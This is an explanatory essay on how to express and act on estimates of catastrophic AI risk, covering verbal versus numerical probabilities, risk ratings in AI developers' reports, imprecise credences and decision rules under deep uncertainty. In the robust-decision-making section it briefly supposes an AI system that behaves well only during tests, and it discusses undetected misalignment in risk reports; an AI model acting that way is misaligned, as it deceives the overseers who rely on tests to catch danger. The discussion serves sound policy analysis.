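Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave underestimation aside. They say that people use high estimates to justify restricting AI, so those who offer such estimates have to answer the charge of bias. This reasonably assigns the burden of proof, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked how they could then be confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

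## Would words serve better than numbers?

If nobody can show whose P(doom) to trust, forecasters could describe the risk in words instead of publishing numbers. Words seem to better reflect how little anyone knows, but both readers and the people who choose the words often misunderstand them.

### The case against numbers

Probabilities usually come from a method, such as counting past accidents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people therefore trust a number more than the same judgment in words, even when the number is a guess. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They want to end this "charade of quantification". They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which gives no probability, but they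 prefer its bluntness to such numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They add that most people can't use very small or very large numbers in decisions without sorting them into categories like "insignificantly small".

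The example is at least as strong an argument against using words. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known that she put the chance of doom at one in seven. Her number exposed the misunderstanding, and Narayanan and Kapoor needed another number to explain how large it was.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the worry about false precision in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those given words, and more willing to gather information first. But using numbers worsened overconfidence when participants made their own estimates, so numbers may be more dangerous for people making estimates than for those reading them.

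### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had agreed the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds this meant. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. The board members had worked on the estimate together without noticing that they disagreed, but when Kent asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

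A CIA survey found the same problem with "serious possibility." The most common reading was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer. Agreement was higher on other words, such as "unlikely," which about 80% of each group put within ten points of 20%.

The general public seems to agree less on what these words mean. Juanchich (2020) reports that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that most people think "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher than "a good chance" of rain. People may likewise take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes extinction than when it describes rain.

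Sherman Kent proposed a short table that gave each phrase a range of odds. Colleagues he called "poets" replied that many readers wouldn't notice the precision. Kent also wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose chances nobody can estimate. Someone who thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is unknowable could still use the word this way to warn officials to make plans. But it wouldn't help officials decide whether to spend more on preventing an AI catastrophe or an asteroid strike, since both are possible.

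### The climate panel's definitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses numbers to define its terms for likelihood. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. The researchers showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and asked what probability the panel's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could look up the definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

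A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% among those who saw no ranges in the text and 17%, still too high, among those who saw them. Across all the terms, ranges reduced the share of readings outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. Some of the sentences were confusing, including one that called it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent, so clearer sentences might have produced better results.

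A larger study suggests that the problem is general. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people read the terms as the panel meant them, and that this rose to 40% when people also saw the numbers.

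Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters exaggerate small risks, and using words instead of numbers could make those risks seem larger still. If people read reports on AI as they read reports on climate, calling catastrophe "very unlikely" could leave them with a much higher probability in mind than publishing a figure of 3% would.

Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside the verbal term and changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. Even then, people may disagree about what kind of probability the range describes. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods are neither frequentist nor Bayesian, because the IPCC uses both kinds of statistics to calculate them.

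### What rounding loses

Even if everyone understood a set of terms perfectly, using them would still mean rounding probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy this rounding loses. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category, as if the forecaster had used a word, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a larger increase means a greater loss of accuracy.

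| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal (US intelligence scale of 2015) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal | 31.4% | 562% |

Replacing numbers with the official seven-word scale reduced most people's accuracy very little. Superforecasters lost more accuracy, especially on forecasts near 0% or 100%. Seven equal categories turn a forecast of 1% into about 7%, which makes the Brier score about fifty times worse if the event doesn't happen.

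Forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal categories, up to 14%, are the most relevant to P(doom). Rounding them made superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, it made Brier scores 3% worse but logarithmic scores 1% better, presumably because it helped people who had been too sure that something wouldn't happen.

These results may not apply to AI catastrophe. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question had an answer that could be checked. Superforecasters' fine distinctions about the next few months are no evidence that anyone can tell a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 1% chance. Friedman and colleagues also rounded the forecasters' numbers afterward instead of asking some forecasters to use words.

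Another weakness of standard scales for AI is that they have few words for small probabilities. The next table gives the most specific term for each of five probabilities on three scales.

| Probability | Sherman Kent's table | US intelligence scale (2015) | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 15% | None | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Remote | Very unlikely |
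| 0.38% | None | Remote | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 1 in a million | None | Remote | Exceptionally unlikely |

Khan's 15% falls into a gap in Sherman Kent's table. The US scale officially starts at 1%, but if we extend "remote" down to zero, as Friedman and colleagues did, that term covers both the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction and a chance of one in a million. With a world population of eight billion, those probabilities correspond to 240 million and 8,000 expected deaths.

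### How institutions describe AI risk

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, mostly uses words. It bases its statements on published evidence and points out gaps in that evidence. On loss of control, it gives no probability of its own and says that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) relies more on thresholds. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of the largest risks, in either numbers or words. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

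Thresholds are useful only if companies state them clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and many elements were missing or vague.

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April 2026, it described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", keeping the same main term despite the increase.

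In June, the summary of another Anthropic document said "low" where the main text said "very low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary. Two months later, Anthropic raised the rating itself to "low". Axios reported the change in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which said the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic rated the risk "low" again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Readers could see that the rating had gone up, but not whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

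Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a detailed argument instead of a number to support its claim that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It adds that if such misalignment has gone unnoticed, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate any catastrophic harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide by an outside reader, calls the report's other two threat models less formal than this one.

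But nobody can multiply these words. If "very unlikely" means a 10% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would work, there is a 4% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail. If the words mean 1% and 80%, that chance is 0.2%. Both readings are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of twenty.

Outsiders can challenge an argument once it is published, so a verbal risk rating with published reasons is more useful to critics than a percentage without them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low.

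Anthropic does use numbers where it can measure something. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 considers whether AI has doubled the company's pace of development, and finds no sustained doubling. Numbers can also describe more than one outcome. MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. Their answers show how bad they expect each risk to be, as well as how likely they think the worst outcome is.

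### Likelihood and confidence

We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows almost nothing about a trial might also give a 50% chance of a guilty verdict, but with low confidence. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser want analysts to report probability and confidence separately. They divide confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate.

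Analysts often use one term for both likelihood and confidence. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence report on whether Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that he had, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true or thought the evidence was weaker.

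Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" is ambiguous in the same way. It said in a later document that the new rating reflected "our increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. Greater uncertainty about a very small risk can be a good reason to raise the estimate, as Ord and colleagues argued. But the company could also have kept its estimate and reported less confidence in it.

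Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on two of the three parts of confidence, the quality of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. The third part, how much new information could change the estimate, can matter just as much to an official. Suppose two analysts both give a 10% chance of catastrophe. One expects a test next year that has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 46% and will otherwise lower it to 1%. The other expects to learn nothing new. Only the first analyst's forecast gives the official a reason to consider waiting for the test.

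Neither words nor numbers help much if the event is vaguely defined, so Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define it as precisely as possible before saying how likely it is.

A government could report the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction through AI in any of these ways:

- Words only: AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction by 2100.
- A bare number: There is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
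- A range with its basis: In a 2022 tournament, 29 AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. Their median was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. These are personal judgments, and four months of debate hardly changed them.

Some readers would take the first version to mean 1% and others 33%. The second leaves out the disagreement among the experts and the source of the number. The third is the most informative, and someone who distrusts all the estimates could still accept it as an accurate report of what forecasters believe. But it is much longer than the others, so journalists may well shorten it to "experts say 3%".

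## Can decisions be justified without a single number?

An official who reads that estimates of human extinction through AI by 2100 run from 0.38% to 3% may not need to narrow the range before deciding what to do, because often it only matters whether the probability is above or below a certain level. Karnofsky similarly argues that someone who can buy Apple stock at half its market price can be confident that this is a good idea without knowing how likely the stock is to reach any particular price.

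### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the probability of extinction, p, and extinction would cost 1,000 units. On average the measure saves p/2 × 1,000, or 500p, so it is worth adopting if p is above 0.2%. In general,

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss).

The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

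| Probability of extinction | Do nothing | Adopt the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.38% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 3% | 30 | 16 |
| 10% | 100 | 51 |

In the 2022 tournament, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These figures differ by a factor of eight, but the measure is worth taking at either one. A range from 0.01% to 10% doesn't show whether to take the measure, because it loses 0.95 at the bottom of the range and gains 49 at the top.

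A government could therefore defend the measure without naming a probability of extinction, because a sceptic would only have to accept that the probability is above 0.2%. But he might also doubt the other numbers, which are invented here and would be hard to estimate in practice. If the measure removes only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 2%, and the experts and superforecasters no longer agree on whether the probability of extinction is that high.

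### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Philosophers usually model an imprecise credence as a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and together represent one person's beliefs. When that person learns something, every member updates by the usual rule for revising probabilities. A range such as 0.01% to 10% summarizes the members' probabilities for one claim.

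The philosopher James Joyce argues that holding a set of probability functions, rather than just one, is the right response to unspecific evidence and not just a concession to human limits. Suppose a stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence seems to support 54% no better than 18% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. On Joyce's view, you should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude.

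Someone with an imprecise credence can be undecided between two options without thinking they are equally good. If the official thought the measure exactly as good as doing nothing, a small discount would make her adopt it. But if she is undecided because p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, cutting the cost from 1 to 0.9 lowers the break-even probability to 0.18%, which is still inside her range, so she remains undecided.

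Carr (2019) discusses the objection that a range is as arbitrary as a single number. It is hard to say why the official's range should start at 0.01% rather than 0.02%. That difference doesn't matter for this decision because both figures are well below 0.2%, but the difference between starting at 0.19% and starting at 0.21% would matter a great deal.

### Elga's two bets

The example of the toothpaste comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, who rejects Joyce's conclusion. He argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences, because no acceptable rule says how they should guide her choices. He imagines offering her two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

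- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

She knows that she will be offered B straight after A and that her beliefs won't change in between. Taking both bets guarantees her $5. Anyone with an exact credence would take at least one of them, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose her credence runs from 10% to 80%. Each bet is then worth taking at some probabilities in her range but not at others. If a rule lets her refuse any such bet, she may refuse both and miss out on the guaranteed $5.

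Elga considers several ways the bettor could prevent this. She could bet as if the chance of rain were 45%, the middle of her range, but then she would have exact betting odds, which seem as unjustified as an exact credence. She could refuse A and then narrow her range to 60–80%, but refusing a bet isn't evidence of rain. Or she could refuse A and plan to accept B. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, she has no reason to keep to the plan, since B pays the same whether or not she was offered A.

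In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepted that his argument does not work against one rule, the worst-case rule (also called maximin), which chooses the option whose lowest expected value anywhere in the set is highest. Mahtani (2016) works through the numbers in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the woman has refused A, taking B could have an expected value as low as −$7.50, so she would refuse it. If she has taken A, adding B guarantees her $5, whereas stopping there could have an expected value as low as −$5, so she would take B. She can work this out before the first bet, so she is choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, and she takes both bets.

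Elga points out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani doubts that it successfully defends imprecise credences. She argues that people who have them would bet in unstable ways, so they couldn't rely on predictions of their own next choice.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think a decision rule can legitimately allow refusing both bets. The encyclopedia adds that even if every decision rule failed, that would not show the beliefs were wrong. Someone may have good reason to suspend judgment even when it makes choosing harder.

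We can fairly ask a government to avoid Elga's trap by considering its policies together. Otherwise, it might reject a safety measure because the risk from AI could be tiny, then reject a plan to use more AI in hospitals because the risk could be large, even though adopting both would have been better than adopting neither. Elga's objection to plans is also weaker for governments than for a lone gambler. He compares a rule against breaking plans, with no further reason behind it, to a rule against breaking mirrors. But a government has a reason to keep its plans, because companies and citizens rely on them.

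### When the range includes the break-even point

The most permissive common rule is maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* defines it as preferring one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. You may choose any option to which no rival is preferred. If the official's range is 0.38% to 3%, maximality rules out doing nothing, because the measure has a higher expected value throughout that range. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, compares maximality with the worst-case rule and a third rule, E-admissibility. All three reject an option that a rival beats at every probability.

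If her range is 0.01% to 10%, maximality permits both choices. So does E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended and which requires an option to be best at some probability in the range. The two rules differ over compromises. Suppose a weaker measure costs 0.7 and removes a quarter of the risk. Maximality allows it because no single rival beats it across the whole range. E-admissibility rejects it because doing nothing is better when p is below 0.2% and the full measure is better when p is above that. An official who chooses a compromise because she is unsure may therefore be choosing an option that isn't best at any probability in her range.

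The worst-case rule does give an answer. The official should adopt the measure, because its expected cost is at most 51, compared with up to 100 for doing nothing. But the rule uses only the top of her range. Under it, she should still adopt the measure at a price of 49, even though at the bottom of the range the measure saves only 0.05. Anyone who could persuade her to include 10% in her range would in effect decide the policy.

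She could also wait for evidence, but it would have to be strong. Evidence twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't would move her range only to about 0.02–18%, which still includes 0.2%. The evidence would have to be about 20 times as likely in the dangerous world to lift the whole range above 0.2%, or about 55 times as likely in the safe one to bring it all below. If she had started with a range from 0 to 100%, no such evidence would have narrowed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia, and some philosophers conclude that it is never legitimate to hold a range that wide.

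### A measure that might increase the risk

So far we have assumed that the measure reduces the risk, but real policies could increase it. For example, restrictions on careful companies might let a careless one take the lead. Suppose the measure either halves the risk or raises it by a fifth, and the official can't say how likely each is.

An exact P(doom) no longer determines whether to adopt the measure. If p is exactly 3%, the measure produces a net gain of 14 if it works and a net loss of 7 if it backfires. Maximality therefore permits either adopting it or doing nothing, even if the measure is free. The worst-case rule now favors doing nothing instead of adopting the measure, because with a range from 0.01% to 10%, the loss from doing nothing is still up to 100, but the loss with the measure is now up to 121.

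She could calculate how confident she must be that the measure would reduce the risk for it to be worthwhile. The threshold is one third if p is 3% and about two thirds if p is 0.38%. Calculating it shows her what to study next, but if she can't justify any figure for her confidence either, she still can't tell whether the measure is worthwhile.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness when it affects a whole comparison between actions. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. Saving children from malaria looks much better than granting ill children's wishes, but saving a life also affects population size and much else for centuries, and we don't know whether those effects are good or bad overall. If we represent this ignorance with a set of probabilities and apply maximality, we may have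 no reason to prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruists if we take the distant future seriously and acknowledge how uncertain we are.

The conclusion depends on maximality. *Brief notes on key limitations*, a critical post about the paper, objects that Mogensen introduces this rule without arguing for it directly, and that he understates our uncertainty by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered. Other writers argue from this kind of unawareness that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any action to any other.

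Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, is not worried by that argument, because it depends on imprecise credences and Grilo agrees with Elga that credences should be exact. Someone with exact credences always gets a verdict, except in ties. But if she can't say why she chose 0.19% instead of 0.21%, the verdict on the original measure is no better supported than the choice between those numbers. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that an imprecise credence expresses suspended judgment, not just distrust of exact figures, so choosing a figure anyway would misrepresent the person's state of mind.

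Cluelessness is a larger problem for someone trying to improve the next million years than for a government responsible for its citizens' safety over the next few decades. The government can reasonably ignore many of the remote effects that matter to Mogensen's argument, but it still has to consider that a safety law might backfire within ten years.

### Robust decision making

Analysts who plan reservoirs or flood defences often have to work with conflicting models and with probabilities that nobody can justify. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed a method called robust decision making for such problems. Analysts using it look for a policy that does acceptably under many forecasts, rather than the policy that is best under one.

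Analysts start with a candidate policy and simulate it on a computer in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, varying both the models and their inputs. They look for common features of the futures in which it fails, change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again. The revised policy often includes a warning sign to watch for and a decision about what to do if it appears. Water planners in the western United States have used this method to prepare for droughts.

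To apply it here, suppose the measure causes a loss of 20 instead of 1, as a long delay to AI development might. The risk of extinction is 0.01% in one possible future and 10% in the other. A third policy is to run safety tests, which cause a loss of 0.1, and adopt the measure only if they give a warning. Suppose the tests give a warning 80% of the time in the dangerous future and 10% of the time in the safe one, early enough for the measure to work. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best of the three in the same future.

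| Policy | Expected cost in the safe future | Expected cost in the dangerous future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 100 | 30 |
| Adopt the measure now | 20.05 | 70 | 19.95 |
| Test first | 2.2 | 76.1 | 6.1 |

Testing first is fairly close to the best policy in both futures, though never the best, so an official could choose it without saying which future is more likely.

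The result depends on how often the tests catch the danger. If they caught it less than about a third of the time, adopting the measure now would have the smaller maximum regret. The plan could fail if an AI system behaved well only during tests or if a catastrophe came without warning. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and they can't simulate a route to disaster that they haven't thought of.

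The number of possible futures also grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. Ten inputs with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) identifies this growth and unresolvable uncertainty as the two basic obstacles to reasoning about such problems. He warns that organizations are turning to AI language models for help without good evidence that the models can reason well about these problems.

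### When regulators should plan for the worst

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the worst-case rule is usually a bad one for regulators, because it ignores how unlikely the worst case may be and how much people lose by avoiding it. When regulators know the probabilities, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies preventing a disaster that is bad enough or likely enough. He finds the rule more attractive when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, or when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

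Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty with the worst-case rule if preventing the worst case is very expensive or means giving up very large benefits. A technology may have a small or unknown chance of a "miracle" as well as of a catastrophe, and a regulator who looks only at the worst outcome ignores the miracle. For AI, the rule is therefore easier to defend for cheap precautions, such as making companies report serious incidents, than for a ban that might delay cures for common diseases.

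Another difficulty is that every option may have a terrible worst case. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because they forbid both regulation and inaction when each carries some risk. Letting companies continue might lead to extinction. But a pause might allow a less careful country to build a dangerous system first, or delay AI tools that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, comparing outcomes alone doesn't show which to choose. Officials have to judge which story is more plausible, which is the tacit judgment of probability that Tetlock said precaution always requires.

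### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price defends a weaker form of precaution, which he developed with Matthew Connolly and calls "big bang, low bar". On this view, the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with present risks.

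Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm an error would do. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid the serious harm of convicting someone innocent. Wrongly dismissing a danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so Price thinks that those who want to set the danger aside need an exceptionally strong case.

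Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This is a reasonable guide to when a danger deserves attention, but it would be much too demanding as a condition for developing AI. Showing from experience alone that the risk was that low would take about 30 million trials without a catastrophe. Price's principle supports research, monitoring and serious public discussion more clearly than it supports a ban.

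Critics compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. If the loss from extinction is set at a billion units instead of 1,000, the measure is worth taking by the break-even formula whenever the risk is above 1 in 500 million. If the loss is infinite, the measure is worth taking at any probability above zero, however expensive it is. But a measure that might backfire would then have infinite expected benefit and infinite expected harm, and the formula would give no answer.

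In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that some people treat extinction as an infinite loss by counting everyone who might ever be born. They add that even if the loss is finite, a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, so it matters whether anyone can justify the 1% estimate.

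Price replies that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, so the comparison with Pascal doesn't apply. This answers someone who accepts the estimates, but not Narayanan and Kapoor, who say nobody has good grounds for them. A commenter on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that acting on a small probability is often sensible. For example, nobody would want a vital part in a nuclear power station to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

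Karnofsky thinks the difference lies in how well supported the probability is. He would gladly pay a dollar for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but he would not pay a dollar to a stranger who merely claimed that it would save N lives, even though the two offers can have the same calculated expected value. An estimate of AI risk has more support than the stranger's claim but much less than the failure rate of a valve, so the comparison with Pascal is a matter of degree.

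### What a government owes people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government has to explain its reasons to the people who lose out. Their example is a law against releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Such a law would hurt many people and businesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a speculative future risk could persuade them to accept it.

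This places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, whereas Price places it on people who dismiss the danger. The two positions are largely compatible. A city can send an inspector after a report of a gas leak without having enough evidence to demolish the building. Price mostly discusses whether to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor discuss whether to coerce people because of it. The positions conflict when a danger might become impossible to prevent before there is enough evidence to convince all reasonable people.

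Several readers replied that inaction also needs a justification. In an example much like Alexander's starship, one commenter on AI as Normal Technology said that if aliens landed, people would expect the government to keep them away from the population until it understood them better. Another made Tetlock's point that governments can't avoid judging how likely a risk is. People exposed to a risk from AI that they never agreed to could also reasonably ask why the state allows it. On the other side, a reader complained that the discussion left out the enormous losses that restricting AI could cause.

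The principle therefore doesn't automatically favour leaving AI companies alone. But forbidding something is different from failing to prevent it, and most liberal democracies require stronger reasons for forbidding. Forecasts can't settle how much stronger those reasons should be when the possible harm is extinction, because that is a moral question.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Suppose better computer security at AI companies prevents $1.20 of ordinary theft for every $1 it costs, and also reduces the risk of extinction by a tenth. Its benefits exceed its cost even if the risk of extinction is zero, so a government can adopt it without settling the argument about P(doom).

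One reader accepted this test but asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Security alone might not meet that standard. If the probability of extinction is 10%, security lowers it only to 9%, which leaves an expected loss of 90. Adding the original measure, which costs 1 and halves the risk, would reduce that loss to 45. But the measure is worth its cost only if the probability before either policy is above about 0.22%, almost the same break-even point as before, so the government still has to decide whether the risk is above or below it.
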